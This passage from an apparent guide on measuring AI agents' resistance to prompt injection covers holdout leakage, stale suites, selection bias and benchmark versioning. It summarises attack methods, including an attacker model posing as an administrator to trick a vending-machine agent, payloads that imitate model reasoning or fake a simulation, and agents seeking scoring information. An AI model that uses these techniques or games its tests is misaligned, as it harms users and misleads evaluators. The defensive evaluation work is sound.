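A hidden suite gradually leaks if the applied AI team sees its score after every change. Suppose the security team holds 40 cases that no engineer has read, and attacks succeed in 12 of them. An engineer adds a rule that blocks emails with invisible text, and that number falls to 8. She now knows that at least four of the hidden cases depended on invisible text.

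Changes that do nothing can also appear to help. Suppose she tries 20 rewordings of the system prompt, and each randomly changes which attacks succeed but leaves the true success rate at 30%. Usually about 9 to 15 attacks will succeed, but the lowest of the 20 counts will be about 7, or 17%. If she keeps that wording, her results will show a large improvement that doesn't exist. On 40 new cases, the rate should return to about 30%. The effect would usually be smaller with real outcomes, which are less random because hard cases tend to stay hard.

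Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the effect on a larger scale. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows (the holdout). Each row had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout.

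In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) explains that an ordinary holdout gives a fair estimate only while the model is independent of it. That independence ends when a team changes the model in response to a holdout score. His examples include a company's internal benchmark for testing improvements before release. The email assistant's team would use its suite in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the team's access to the holdout. At the invented company, engineers could use a practice suite freely but could query the hidden suite only through the program. If the attack success rates on the two suites were close, the program would return only the practice rate, and the engineers would learn little about the hidden cases. If the rates differed, it would return the hidden rate with random noise added and count that answer against a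 fixed limit. Once the team reached the limit, it would need new cases. Hardt says that the permitted use grows roughly with the square of the number of cases, so a suite twice as large would last about four times as long.

Most injection suites are too small for the mathematical guarantee. The bound that Dwork and colleagues prove requires over a million cases to answer 20 questions to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, even for a team that never overfits. They don't intend those constants for direct use, and looser settings worked with 10,000 rows in their experiment. A company with a few hundred cases can still apply the principle by looking at the hidden score rarely and reporting it coarsely. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a rule for competitions under which the leaderboard changes only when a new entry clearly beats the same team's previous best.

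It isn't clear how much harm repeated scoring does in practice. Hardt wrote in 2015 that unreliable leaderboards were widely observed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which he later co-wrote with Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and others, examined over a hundred public competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But test sets in such competitions are often far larger than 40 cases, and a small injection suite gives much less protection against changes that raise the score by chance.

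### Into the test run

Agents under test have sometimes searched for information about how they would be scored, but an agent can also find it by accident. If the harness stores the list of attacker goals among the test company's documents, an ordinary file search by the email assistant might return it. The list would show the assistant which instruction to ignore, and the suite would record a resistance to injection that the assistant might not have.

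Small clues can have the same effect. If every case uses the same outside address for stolen files, an assistant that remembers earlier sessions may learn to avoid that address. The harness should reset the assistant's memory between cases and vary details like the address. It should also run the success check on a separate machine after the assistant has finished. The team can test whether the assistant looks for answers by leaving a decoy file whose name suggests it contains them and recording any attempt to open it.

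Scoring information can also leak to the attacker and distort a result, if the attacker is a program that learns from the success check. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work on OpenAI's attacking model. The system prompt banned Unicode symbols, and the attacking model won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the check counted Chinese characters as a violation. The rule was presumably aimed at emojis and similar symbols. Wallace and colleagues say that their attacking models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases, which make a system look weaker than it is.

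### Outward to attackers

A runnable environment is the most useful form of a test case for another team, and it is useful to an attacker for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised in a simulation until it found an attack that worked. It then used the attack on the live agent, posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

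Someone who obtained the invented company's suite could rehearse in much the same way, starting from its payloads. A fake mailbox that closely resembles the real product makes the tests better, but it also makes a leak more damaging.

Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one model often failed when Wallace and colleagues tried them on eight others. But a leaked payload can remain dangerous after the newest model resists it, because some customers will still be running an older one. GPT-Red's preprint reproduces attacks that worked on models up to GPT-5.5. The company can search live email for its own payloads, but an attacker who rewords them will be hard to spot, so finding no matches doesn't prove that the suite is safe.

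### GPT-Red: repair or contamination?

OpenAI deliberately trains its production models on attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack by playing against a range of defending models as they trained. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red both to write injections for GPT-5.6's training and to measure how well GPT-5.6 resisted injections.

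There is a strong case for calling this repair, because a successful injection is a fault in the product and leaving customers exposed to keep a test clean would be indefensible. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim of such work on its browser agent as patching exploits before anyone uses them in real attacks. Wallace and colleagues add that models trained on a small, fixed collection of attacks quickly overfit to its patterns. A program that keeps inventing attacks might prevent this. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

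The case for contamination is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle an attacker that uses different methods.

Wallace and colleagues therefore held some material back from GPT-5.6's training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in every test, and 89% in the one where it did best.

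Those results are less impressive than one failure in 2,000, but they are better evidence because they show that the training carried over to stronger attacks and to kinds of work left out of the injection training. The test is still not fully separate from the training, since a strong attack may use the same trick as a weak one.

Attacks from other sources provide a cleaner test. After the researchers corrected one misgraded result, GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 contest. But human attackers had succeeded in only 13% of that contest's scenarios against the much older GPT-5.1, so the set left little room for improvement. Nobody had revised its payloads against GPT-5.6, either. GPT-Red did make new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, and under 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of these tests combines an unfamiliar attacker with attacks adapted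 to GPT-5.6.

The Gray Swan benchmark at least draws its attacks from a different source. Even the lower of the two published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% within 15 attempts, shows that the model was still vulnerable to other people's attacks.

Anyone using GPT-Red to compare OpenAI's models also needs to know which of them trained on its attacks. The preprint says that OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2, while the announcement says since GPT-5.3. A comparison between those two models could be fair if both were trained this way, but badly skewed if only GPT-5.3 was.

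Training on GPT-Red's attacks is a sensible fix, but GPT-Red is then no longer an independent test of the models it helped to train. The same thing happens on a small scale at the invented company whenever an engineer fixes a fault that a held-out case exposed. The security team then needs to replace that case, preferably with one that uses a different technique.

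## How a test set goes stale

A test suite is stale when its results no longer reflect the attacks a system faces, which can happen even if the suite never leaks. At the hypothetical company, the same payloads succeeded 30% of the time one year and 5% the next. The managers need to rule out four kinds of staleness before they attribute the drop to improvements in the product.

If an assistant used to send out a file when the test payloads told it to and now refuses, it may have learned to resist only those particular payloads, either because the model's training included similar wordings or because an engineer tuned a filter on them. A tester can check by rewording the payloads while keeping the same goal. If the assistant sends the file again, the original payloads are stale.

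The scores may also have reached a floor or a ceiling. When nearly every attack fails or nearly every attack succeeds, the suite can't show which of two assistants resists attacks better.

The simulated tools may no longer resemble the product's. If the real assistant now searches files through a new tool and the fake mailbox still has the old one, some attacks will fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's resistance. If the scripted agent that always obeys the payload no longer scores 100%, something in the environment has broken. This check won't detect tools the suite lacks, such as a calendar added to the product.

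Finally, attackers may have moved on to other techniques or goals. The suite's scores won't show this, because they cover only the attacks it contains. The team has to look at incident reports, contests and its own testers' recent findings.

Each cause needs a different repair. A thousand new wordings won't help a suite whose mailbox is out of date.

### New payloads for the same tasks

An exercise CAISI published in January 2025 shows how misleading old payloads can be. It used AgentDojo to test Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the model in 11% of cases.

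Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Without the held-out tasks, the 81% might have come from payloads fitted to a few requests. The new attacks also worked in the bank, Slack and travel environments, so they didn't depend much on the details of the workspace either.

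In this exercise, 11% was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but the new Sonnet may still have been better than the old one. CAISI found it much more resistant to the existing attacks, but doesn't report how the older version performed against the new ones. To measure progress, a team has to run new attacks against both versions.

A program can do some of the red teamers' work. In a 2026 experiment with AgentDojo's cases, a language model rewrote the payloads over six rounds, with only each attempt's success or failure as feedback. The target agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the PIGuard filter screened tool output for injections. AgentDojo's standard "important instructions" payload never succeeded against this setup, but the rewritten payloads succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

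The rewritten payloads succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when it left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can add an item to a to-do list that reads as ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instruction-like text has little to detect. The email assistant's suite should therefore include some open-ended requests, even though they are harder to score.

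Six rounds is not many, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, the rewritten payloads reached only 4.6%. The zero was misleading for both models, but much less so for Gemini.

### From nearly 100% to nearly saturated

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the source of the attempt-by-attempt figures for Opus 4.5, went from almost unbeatable to nearly useless for some models in about a year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how Gray Swan built it from successful attacks in the 2025 contest. Gray Swan filtered these with a stricter judge model and sampled up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, for a total of 4,700.

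The later results come from Anthropic's system cards and reports about them. The source for May 2026 is Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that doesn't give the number of attempts.

| Date | What the test covered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, release of the benchmark | Direct and indirect attacks on 44 behaviours, 19 models | 20% to 60% of behaviours after one query, and nearly 100% for most models after ten |
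| November 2025, launch of Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had worked on several models; direct attacks possibly included | Opus 4.5: 63.0% within 100 attempts |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 card | Indirect attacks only, 19 scenarios, corrected grading | Within 100 attempts, Opus 4.5: 16.5%; Opus 4.6: 14.8%, or 21.7% with extended thinking |
| May 2026, launch of Opus 4.8 | Number of attempts not stated | Opus 4.7: 6.0%; Opus 4.8: about 9.6% |

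The figures in the table fall from 100% to under 10%, but they don't all come from a single test. Opus 4.5 appears twice, at 63.0% and 16.5%. The first figure may include direct attacks, and Anthropic says that it and Gray Swan corrected grading errors before publishing the second. Models have improved, but these four rows don't show by how much.

The differences within the February row are also small. With 19 scenarios, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is equivalent to about a third of one scenario. Extended thinking made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable, by the equivalent of 1.3 scenarios. This puzzled Anthropic because its other tests didn't show the same effect, but Anthropic couldn't investigate because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and transcripts hidden from it.

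By June 2026 Anthropic was using the newer Gray Swan benchmark, which has 28 scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated the older benchmark. The replacement is already almost stale for Claude models, but it is still informative for other companies' models. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts is 2.0%, equivalent to about half a scenario. Schneier quotes rates for other companies' models ranging from 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

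### A stronger attacker for the same model

Anthropic's computer-use test is a cleaner example of a floor, because Anthropic's later test of the same model showed that the original zero reflected the limits of the attacker. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade. Against the same model, again with extended thinking and no added safeguards, it succeeded 28.0% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

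The stronger attacker created the opposite problem, a ceiling. Within 200 attempts, its success rates against Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were identical, at 78.6% with extended thinking and 85.7% without. Only the one-attempt rates differed, at 28.0% for Opus 4.5 and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. When rates reach a ceiling, a team can often still tell models apart by reporting results for fewer attempts, but when no attack succeeds within 200 attempts, it needs better attacks.

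Anthropic also published the old attacker's results on the new model. Without extended thinking, the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts fell from 28.6% for Opus 4.5 to 7.14% for Opus 4.6. Publishing these results was good practice and took little extra work, and it let readers compare the two models on the old series before the new one replaced it.

Attack success rates near zero also hide differences between defences. In the experiment with rewritten payloads, AgentDojo's standard payload succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter placed in front of that model would look nearly perfect.

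### Tools and tasks from an earlier kind of agent

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo's tasks have become too simple to represent the agents that companies now deploy. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can plan both steps, opening the file and sending the money, before it reads anything. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing outside data.

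AgentDojo favours defences that hold the agent to its first plan. It also favours filters that remove every instruction in outside content, because few of the instructions there are useful. On a real shopping site, a page may tell the agent to log in before paying, and the agent has to comply to finish the job.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals across shopping, GitHub and daily life, which make 560 cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

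Some defences that did well on AgentDojo completed few or none of the 60 tasks. GPT-4o completed 32 without a defence or an attack. It completed 5 with the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues had tried, in which the model picks its tools in advance. It completed none with CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program and tracks where data comes from. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but an assistant that did nothing would have the same rate.

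Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, gives the most informative result because it remained usable. Its attack success rate was 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard style of payload, so new wording doesn't explain the increase. But AgentDyn has new goals, tasks and tools, and the comparison can't show which of these caused the increase.

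An unrealistic environment can also exaggerate the danger. AgentDojo plants one injection in the main text of a website that belongs to a harmless person called Dora. Li and colleagues object that an outside attacker couldn't normally write there, and that a defence can't tell the attacker's words from Dora's. AgentDyn puts the injection in an advertising banner, which outsiders can buy.

AgentDyn's agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to carry on without asking. If the company's email assistant asks before it sends a file, AgentDyn doesn't test what may be the assistant's most important protection. Li and colleagues also concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They concentrate on older models because the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families were probably trained on AgentDojo's standard payload, although the paper doesn't test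 this. AgentDyn updates the tasks and tools, but a team would still have to supply new payloads.

### A contest for indirect injections

Contests are one way to collect new payloads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

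An attack had to succeed and also conceal itself. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply gave the attack away. AgentDojo doesn't require concealment, which matters because an employee who sees from the summary that a file has been sent out can at least raise the alarm. A suite without this requirement may be testing attacks that real attackers would no longer consider good enough.

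Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus 4.5 in 13. They could see the whole conversation before writing their payload and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

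Some of the best techniques were old. The most successful, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, was already a common strategy in the earlier Gray Swan contest. Promises of reward and threats of punishment came third, and researchers had discussed those for years. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical payloads that present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A team that drops a technique because its old payloads fail may therefore be dropping one that still works with new payloads.

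The attack goals in a test set go out of date too. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found that AgentDojo had no goals for running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk or sending tailored phishing emails to the user's contacts. CAISI added goals of all three kinds, and the agent frequently carried them out.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. The 1,130 attacks in ART's replacement seem to come from a later round, since its targets included Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't in this round.

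### Attacks chosen because they beat one model

New attacks can mislead as badly as old ones if a team collects them from only one system. Suppose two models, Old and New, are equally easy to attack. Of 1,000 candidate payloads, 100 can work on Old and 100 can work on New, including 30 that can work on both. On each model, the payloads that can work succeed half the time, and the rest never succeed. Trying every payload once on each model would give an expected attack success rate of 5% for both.

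Instead, the tester tries all 1,000 once on Old and keeps the 50 or so that work. When the harness reruns those 50 on Old, about 25 succeed, a rate of 50%. Only about 15 of the 50 are also on New's list, so 7 or 8 succeed there, a rate of 15%. The attack success rate appears to fall by more than two-thirds, although New is no harder to attack than Old.

If the team uses the tester's first run as the baseline, the rate appears to fall from 100% to 15%. Some of the invented company's fall from 30% to 5% could have the same cause, because its testers found their payloads by attacking last year's assistant.

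The tester can fix this by putting the same effort into attacking New. If the tester finds another 50 payloads that way and adds them to the set, both models score about 32.5% on the combined set, ignoring any payloads found twice. That is still far above the 5% for all candidates, because the set contains only proven attacks. The combined set can be used to compare the two models, but not to estimate how often an arbitrary payload would work.

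The contest data contains this bias. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on every model, including the one each attack had originally beaten. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the set had originally beaten Opus 4.5, but at least half of the attacks that had originally beaten models in the Claude and GPT families succeeded against the same models again. At least 22 of the 67 successes therefore probably came from those 44 attacks. Excluding the 44 would lower the rate to about 1.7%.

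The same method can show when the bias is too small to explain a difference between models. In this set, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was. With a limit of nine attacks in each of 41 scenarios, at most 369 could have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would have worked on it too, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore more resistant to the attacks in this set, though nobody had yet revised them against it.

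Excluding each model's own attacks is only a partial fix. Attacks that beat strong models tend to be stronger, so the strongest model would not be tested on the hardest ones. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern.

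Comparing two models is fairer when the attacks were found against a third model rather than against one of the two, provided the third is resistant enough. A company that can attack only one system should probably choose the most resistant one available, since attacks that succeed against it are the most likely to work on other systems.

### What a fixed suite can still show

Dziemian and colleagues say that existing static suites still run outdated attacks that are becoming irrelevant, and Anthropic warns that static suites can give "a false sense of security". CAISI's results of 11% and 81% support both claims. A low attack success rate on a public static suite is now very weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who has studied it.

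A high attack success rate on an old test set is still strong evidence that the system wouldn't withstand a real attack. If last year's public payloads can get a file out of the company, an attacker could do the same by copying them, so the team doesn't need to settle how realistic its test is.

With fixed payloads, testers can also isolate the effect of a change in the product. In the contest benchmark, the same attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with its thinking mode on and 35% with it off. The contest had used the thinking version, so the selection bias should have made it look worse, but it still did better.

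Old payloads are still useful alongside adaptive attacks, because an assistant could pass an adaptive test and still fall for a payload that has been public since 2024. In the experiment with rewritten payloads, the program's payloads sometimes did worse than AgentDojo's standard one, especially against weak defences, because the program had to produce something different from its starting examples.

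For the applied AI team, the most important use is catching faults that return. ART may have caught one in May 2026, when Digital Applied reported an attack success rate of about 9.6% for Opus 4.8, compared with about 6.0% for Opus 4.7. It's hard to rule out chance without the number of scenarios and attempts. But the result gave the developer a reason to look even though the benchmark was nearly saturated, and a rise from a low rate is easier to notice than a further fall.

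A low attack success rate on a static suite does not measure robustness, although it is quoted that way in marketing. A team should stop quoting it for that purpose but keep the fixed cases, which have other uses.

### When to refresh, archive or retire a case

The company needs a measured set for calculating the attack success rate and a regression set for checking that old fixes still work. Most ageing cases should move from the measured set to the regression set instead of being deleted.

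| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A reworded payload succeeds where the stored one fails | Put the new payload in the measured set and keep the old one as a regression test |
| Stored and fresh payloads have both failed for several releases | Move the case to the regression set, and look for harder goals or a stronger attacker |
| The attack succeeds against every version | Keep the case, because it records an open fault, and report fewer attempts if versions need separating |
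| The product's tools or data formats have changed | Rebuild the environment and run the scripted agents before using the case again |
| No supported version has the feature, or an attacker can no longer write in that place | Retire the case and archive it with its transcripts |
| The goal or the success check was wrong | Withdraw the result, correct the case and rescore the stored runs |

Teams should not retire a test case only because it is old. A case with severe consequences should stay in the regression set for as long as the assistant has the tool that the attack misuses. Running it is a small burden compared with losing the salary file. If the regression set becomes too slow, the team can run the less serious cases only before a release.

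The archive should record when and why each case was removed, because products sometimes regain features. If the company drops file search this year and restores it two years later, an engineer should be able to find the cases that covered it.

Dropping easy cases changes the score even if the assistant stays the same. If 2 of 40 attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 5%. If the team then removes 20 cases that no version has failed in a year, the rate rises to 10% (2 of 20). The refreshed suite therefore needs a new comparability version.

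Changes to the model, filter or tools are better triggers for a refresh than a fixed schedule, because they make old payloads fail. But attackers don't wait for the company's releases, so a quarterly check is a reasonable minimum. The testers could follow CAISI's design on a small scale by writing new payloads on a random half of the employee requests and testing them on the other half. If the stored payloads succeed 5% of the time and the new ones 35%, the test set is stale. If the new ones also succeed only about 5% of the time, despite a serious effort to write effective ones, the low rate is more believable.

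To find out whether the assistant has improved since last year, the testers would have to put the same effort into attacking last year's version. They should do this before the supplier withdraws the old model.

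## Version numbers and comparison across versions

Suppose an engineer at the invented company notices that the success check misses files pasted into the body of a message. She fixes one line, and the team updates the harness from version 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. The assistant hasn't changed, but its attack success rate rises from 20% to 26% because the check now counts attacks it used to miss. Anyone who saw only the small change in version number would expect the old and new results to match.

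Most software version numbers follow semantic versioning, which has separate numbers for major, minor and patch releases. Programmers use these numbers to judge whether code that relies on the software will still run, but they can't use them to judge whether two test scores are comparable. Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a correction to a scoring program or to the loading of a dataset as a patch, the smallest kind of release, even though such a correction can change scores. Removing a test is a major release, although it doesn't affect the scores on any other test.

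### The N-X scheme

Each test in the Inspect Evals collection has its own version, separate from the software's. *Task Versioning* gives this version the form N-X. N, the comparability version, is a number that rises whenever old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Maintainers raise it for changes to the data, prompts or scoring, for corrections that affect results, and for changes to settings that influence the model. X is a letter that changes when the way of calling the test changes. Renaming an option changes X because old commands stop working, and adding an option changes X because an older version would reject a command that uses it.

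A new test starts at 1-A, and neither the number nor the letter goes backwards. A test at 1-C can move to 2-C, or to 2-D if both parts change, but never to 2-A. Every new version needs a changelog entry. The company could apply the scheme to its email suite as follows.

| Change | N | X |
|---|---|---|
| The team adds 80 cases | Rises | Same |
| The success check starts counting pasted text | Rises | Same |
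| The harness gives the assistant more time | Rises | Same |
| The team renames the option for the number of attempts | Same | Changes |
| The applied AI team adds a filter to the assistant | Same | Same |

The filter changes neither part because it belongs to the system under test. It goes in the run record instead.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, as an example. The test moved from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, after its maintainers raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, which could affect scores, and made the processor and memory settings adjustable.

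In the example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. (These scores are made up for illustration.) The newer model may be better, or it may have benefited from the extra time. One remedy is to backfill, which means rerunning the older model on the newer version. GPT-4o then gets 92.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5. The other is to freeze the test and run the newer model on the old version. GPT-5 then gets 94.0%, and the gap shrinks to 3.1 points. The standard errors in the example are four to seven points, so none of these gaps would be clear evidence of a difference.

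In an injection suite, extra time may raise the attack success rate, because the assistant reaches the planted message in more runs.

The N-X scheme has limits. N rises by one whether the change is a small correction or a complete rewrite, so a reader has to open the changelog to learn how much changed. Tests in the same group share version changes, so if the company kept its attacks and their harmless twins in one group, correcting a single twin would raise N for the attacks as well. The scheme also depends on a maintainer noticing that a change could affect scores. When in doubt, I'd raise N, because a missed increase can lead to managers seeing a false trend, while a needless one takes someone a few minutes to check in the changelog.

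### Separate versions for task, data, model and code

MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, records more detail. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe four kinds of version:

- The task version changes when the method of evaluation does, for instance when the maintainers adopt a different way of sampling the data.
- The dataset version points to one exact revision of the data, and changes when someone removes duplicates or corrects labels.
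- The model version names a particular checkpoint or a version of a hosted service.
- The code version is the ordinary version of the MTEB software.

Recording all four component versions helps a team narrow down why its score changed. If only the dataset version differs, the team can compare the two revisions of the data. The four versions don't show whether the scores are still comparable, which is the sole purpose of N. A suite can use both, with a comparability version beside the headline result and the component versions in the run record.

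The code version deserves the most suspicion. Some of the models that MTEB tests expect a short label in front of each text, and Chung and colleagues found that the BGE family scored far below its published results until they added support for these labels. The data and the models could have stayed the same while the scores rose. With semantic versioning, maintainers make only a limited promise about compatibility, and they sometimes break it. Chung and colleagues admit that MTEB sometimes introduced incompatible changes in minor and patch releases during a large reorganisation, which frustrated its users.

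### What changed between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 tasks to do through a computer's command line. Its datasets follow semantic versioning, according to Terminal-Bench's *Versioning*. The move from 2.0 to 2.1 revised 28 of the tasks, though the version numbers make it look minor.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in the tasks of a released benchmark. In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Twelve tasks depended on outside software or web content that had changed since the release. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory to run even the correct solution. Some tasks had more than one fault. The benchmark had gone through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat it before release.

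To measure the effect, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The overall order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The published pass rates for the 28 revised tasks imply that the repairs raised the average score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 points. Five tasks account for 3.4 of those points, and in one of them the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs lowered scores. On one task, a broken environment had left the test with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong ones, and the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

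Old scores can't be converted into new ones by adding four points, because the change differed between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they rarely solved in either version. An injection suite would have the same problem. Correcting its check for pasted files would raise the rate for an assistant that tends to paste files but not for one that tends to attach them.

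Buchanan and colleagues also tested the kind of change that led to version 4 of MLE-Bench. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another. Most of that gap closed when the time limit was extended by up to 32 times, so the gap had mostly reflected a difference in speed.

The Chinese developer Z.ai had already released its own repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, called Verified, and reported that correcting the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Buchanan and colleagues point out that some tasks differ in difficulty between Verified and version 2.1. Where an instruction did not match its test, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the test checks, which gives the agent part of the answer. Version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. A result labelled only "repaired Terminal-Bench"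 could come from either version.

### What a bare "AgentDojo score" leaves out

AgentDojo's tasks have their own version numbers, and the copy in Inspect fixes them all at 1.2.1. In early 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published a fork, a separate copy that its developers can change independently. *AgentDojo-Inspect* lists four changes: it connects AgentDojo to the Inspect framework, corrects faulty tasks and removes some poor ones, adds attacker goals to the office workspace that involve stealing data in bulk, and adds a terminal environment that tests whether an attacker can run programs on the user's computer.

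The original project has since adopted the new workspace goals and most of the fork's corrections, which probably explains part of the workspace's growth from 6 attacker goals in 2024 to 14 in Inspect's copy. Some corrections still exist only in the fork, so even two runs from the same month can use different versions of the suite when both are reported as AgentDojo.

NIST concluded from the government's tests that shared frameworks need continuous improvement and expansion. Such changes surely help testers find faults, but each one also makes new scores impossible to compare with earlier ones unless someone links the versions.

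The settings matter as well. By default, Inspect's copy of the framework by Debenedetti and colleagues replaces the ordinary workspace with the enlarged one, which has 42 user tasks and 15 attacker goals. If the harness pairs every task with every goal, a default run has

42 × 15 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 1,014 cases.

AgentDojo's 2024 release had 629 test cases, and Inspect's copy has 944 without the enlarged workspace. The same 300 successful attacks would give a rate of 47.7% on the 2024 release, 31.8% on Inspect's copy without the enlarged workspace, and 29.6% with it.

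A "score" could mean the share of user tasks completed, with or without an attack, where high is good, or the attack success rate, where high is bad. A usable citation therefore needs to name the metric, the task version, the copy of the software, the environments included and the attack. The comparability version alone doesn't identify all of these. Inspect's copy is at 2-A, but the only changelog entry for it, from February 2026, records a move to the new numbering scheme. The results published with that copy date from June 2025, before the scheme applied to it.

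### Two systems that both score 20%

Suppose version 1 of the company's suite has 200 cases. Attacks succeed against last year's assistant, system A, in 40 of them, or 20%. For version 2, the security team drops 50 cases that had become too easy to resist, keeps the other 150 and adds 80 new ones. Attacks succeed against this year's assistant, system B, in 46 of the 230 cases, which is also 20%. The managers could reasonably conclude that a year's work on defences did not help.

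The 150 cases in both versions are anchor cases, which the team keeps unchanged to link results across the two versions. The team can look up A's results on these cases in last year's records, and it can backfill A by running it on the 80 new cases.

| Cases | A on version 1 | B on version 2 | A on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dropped | 2 (4.0%) | Not run | Not run |
| 150 anchor cases | 38 (25.3%) | 12 (8.0%) | 38 (25.3%) |
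| 80 new | Not run | 34 (42.5%) | 52 (65.0%) |
| Whole version | 40 of 200 (20.0%) | 46 of 230 (20.0%) | 90 of 230 (39.1%) |

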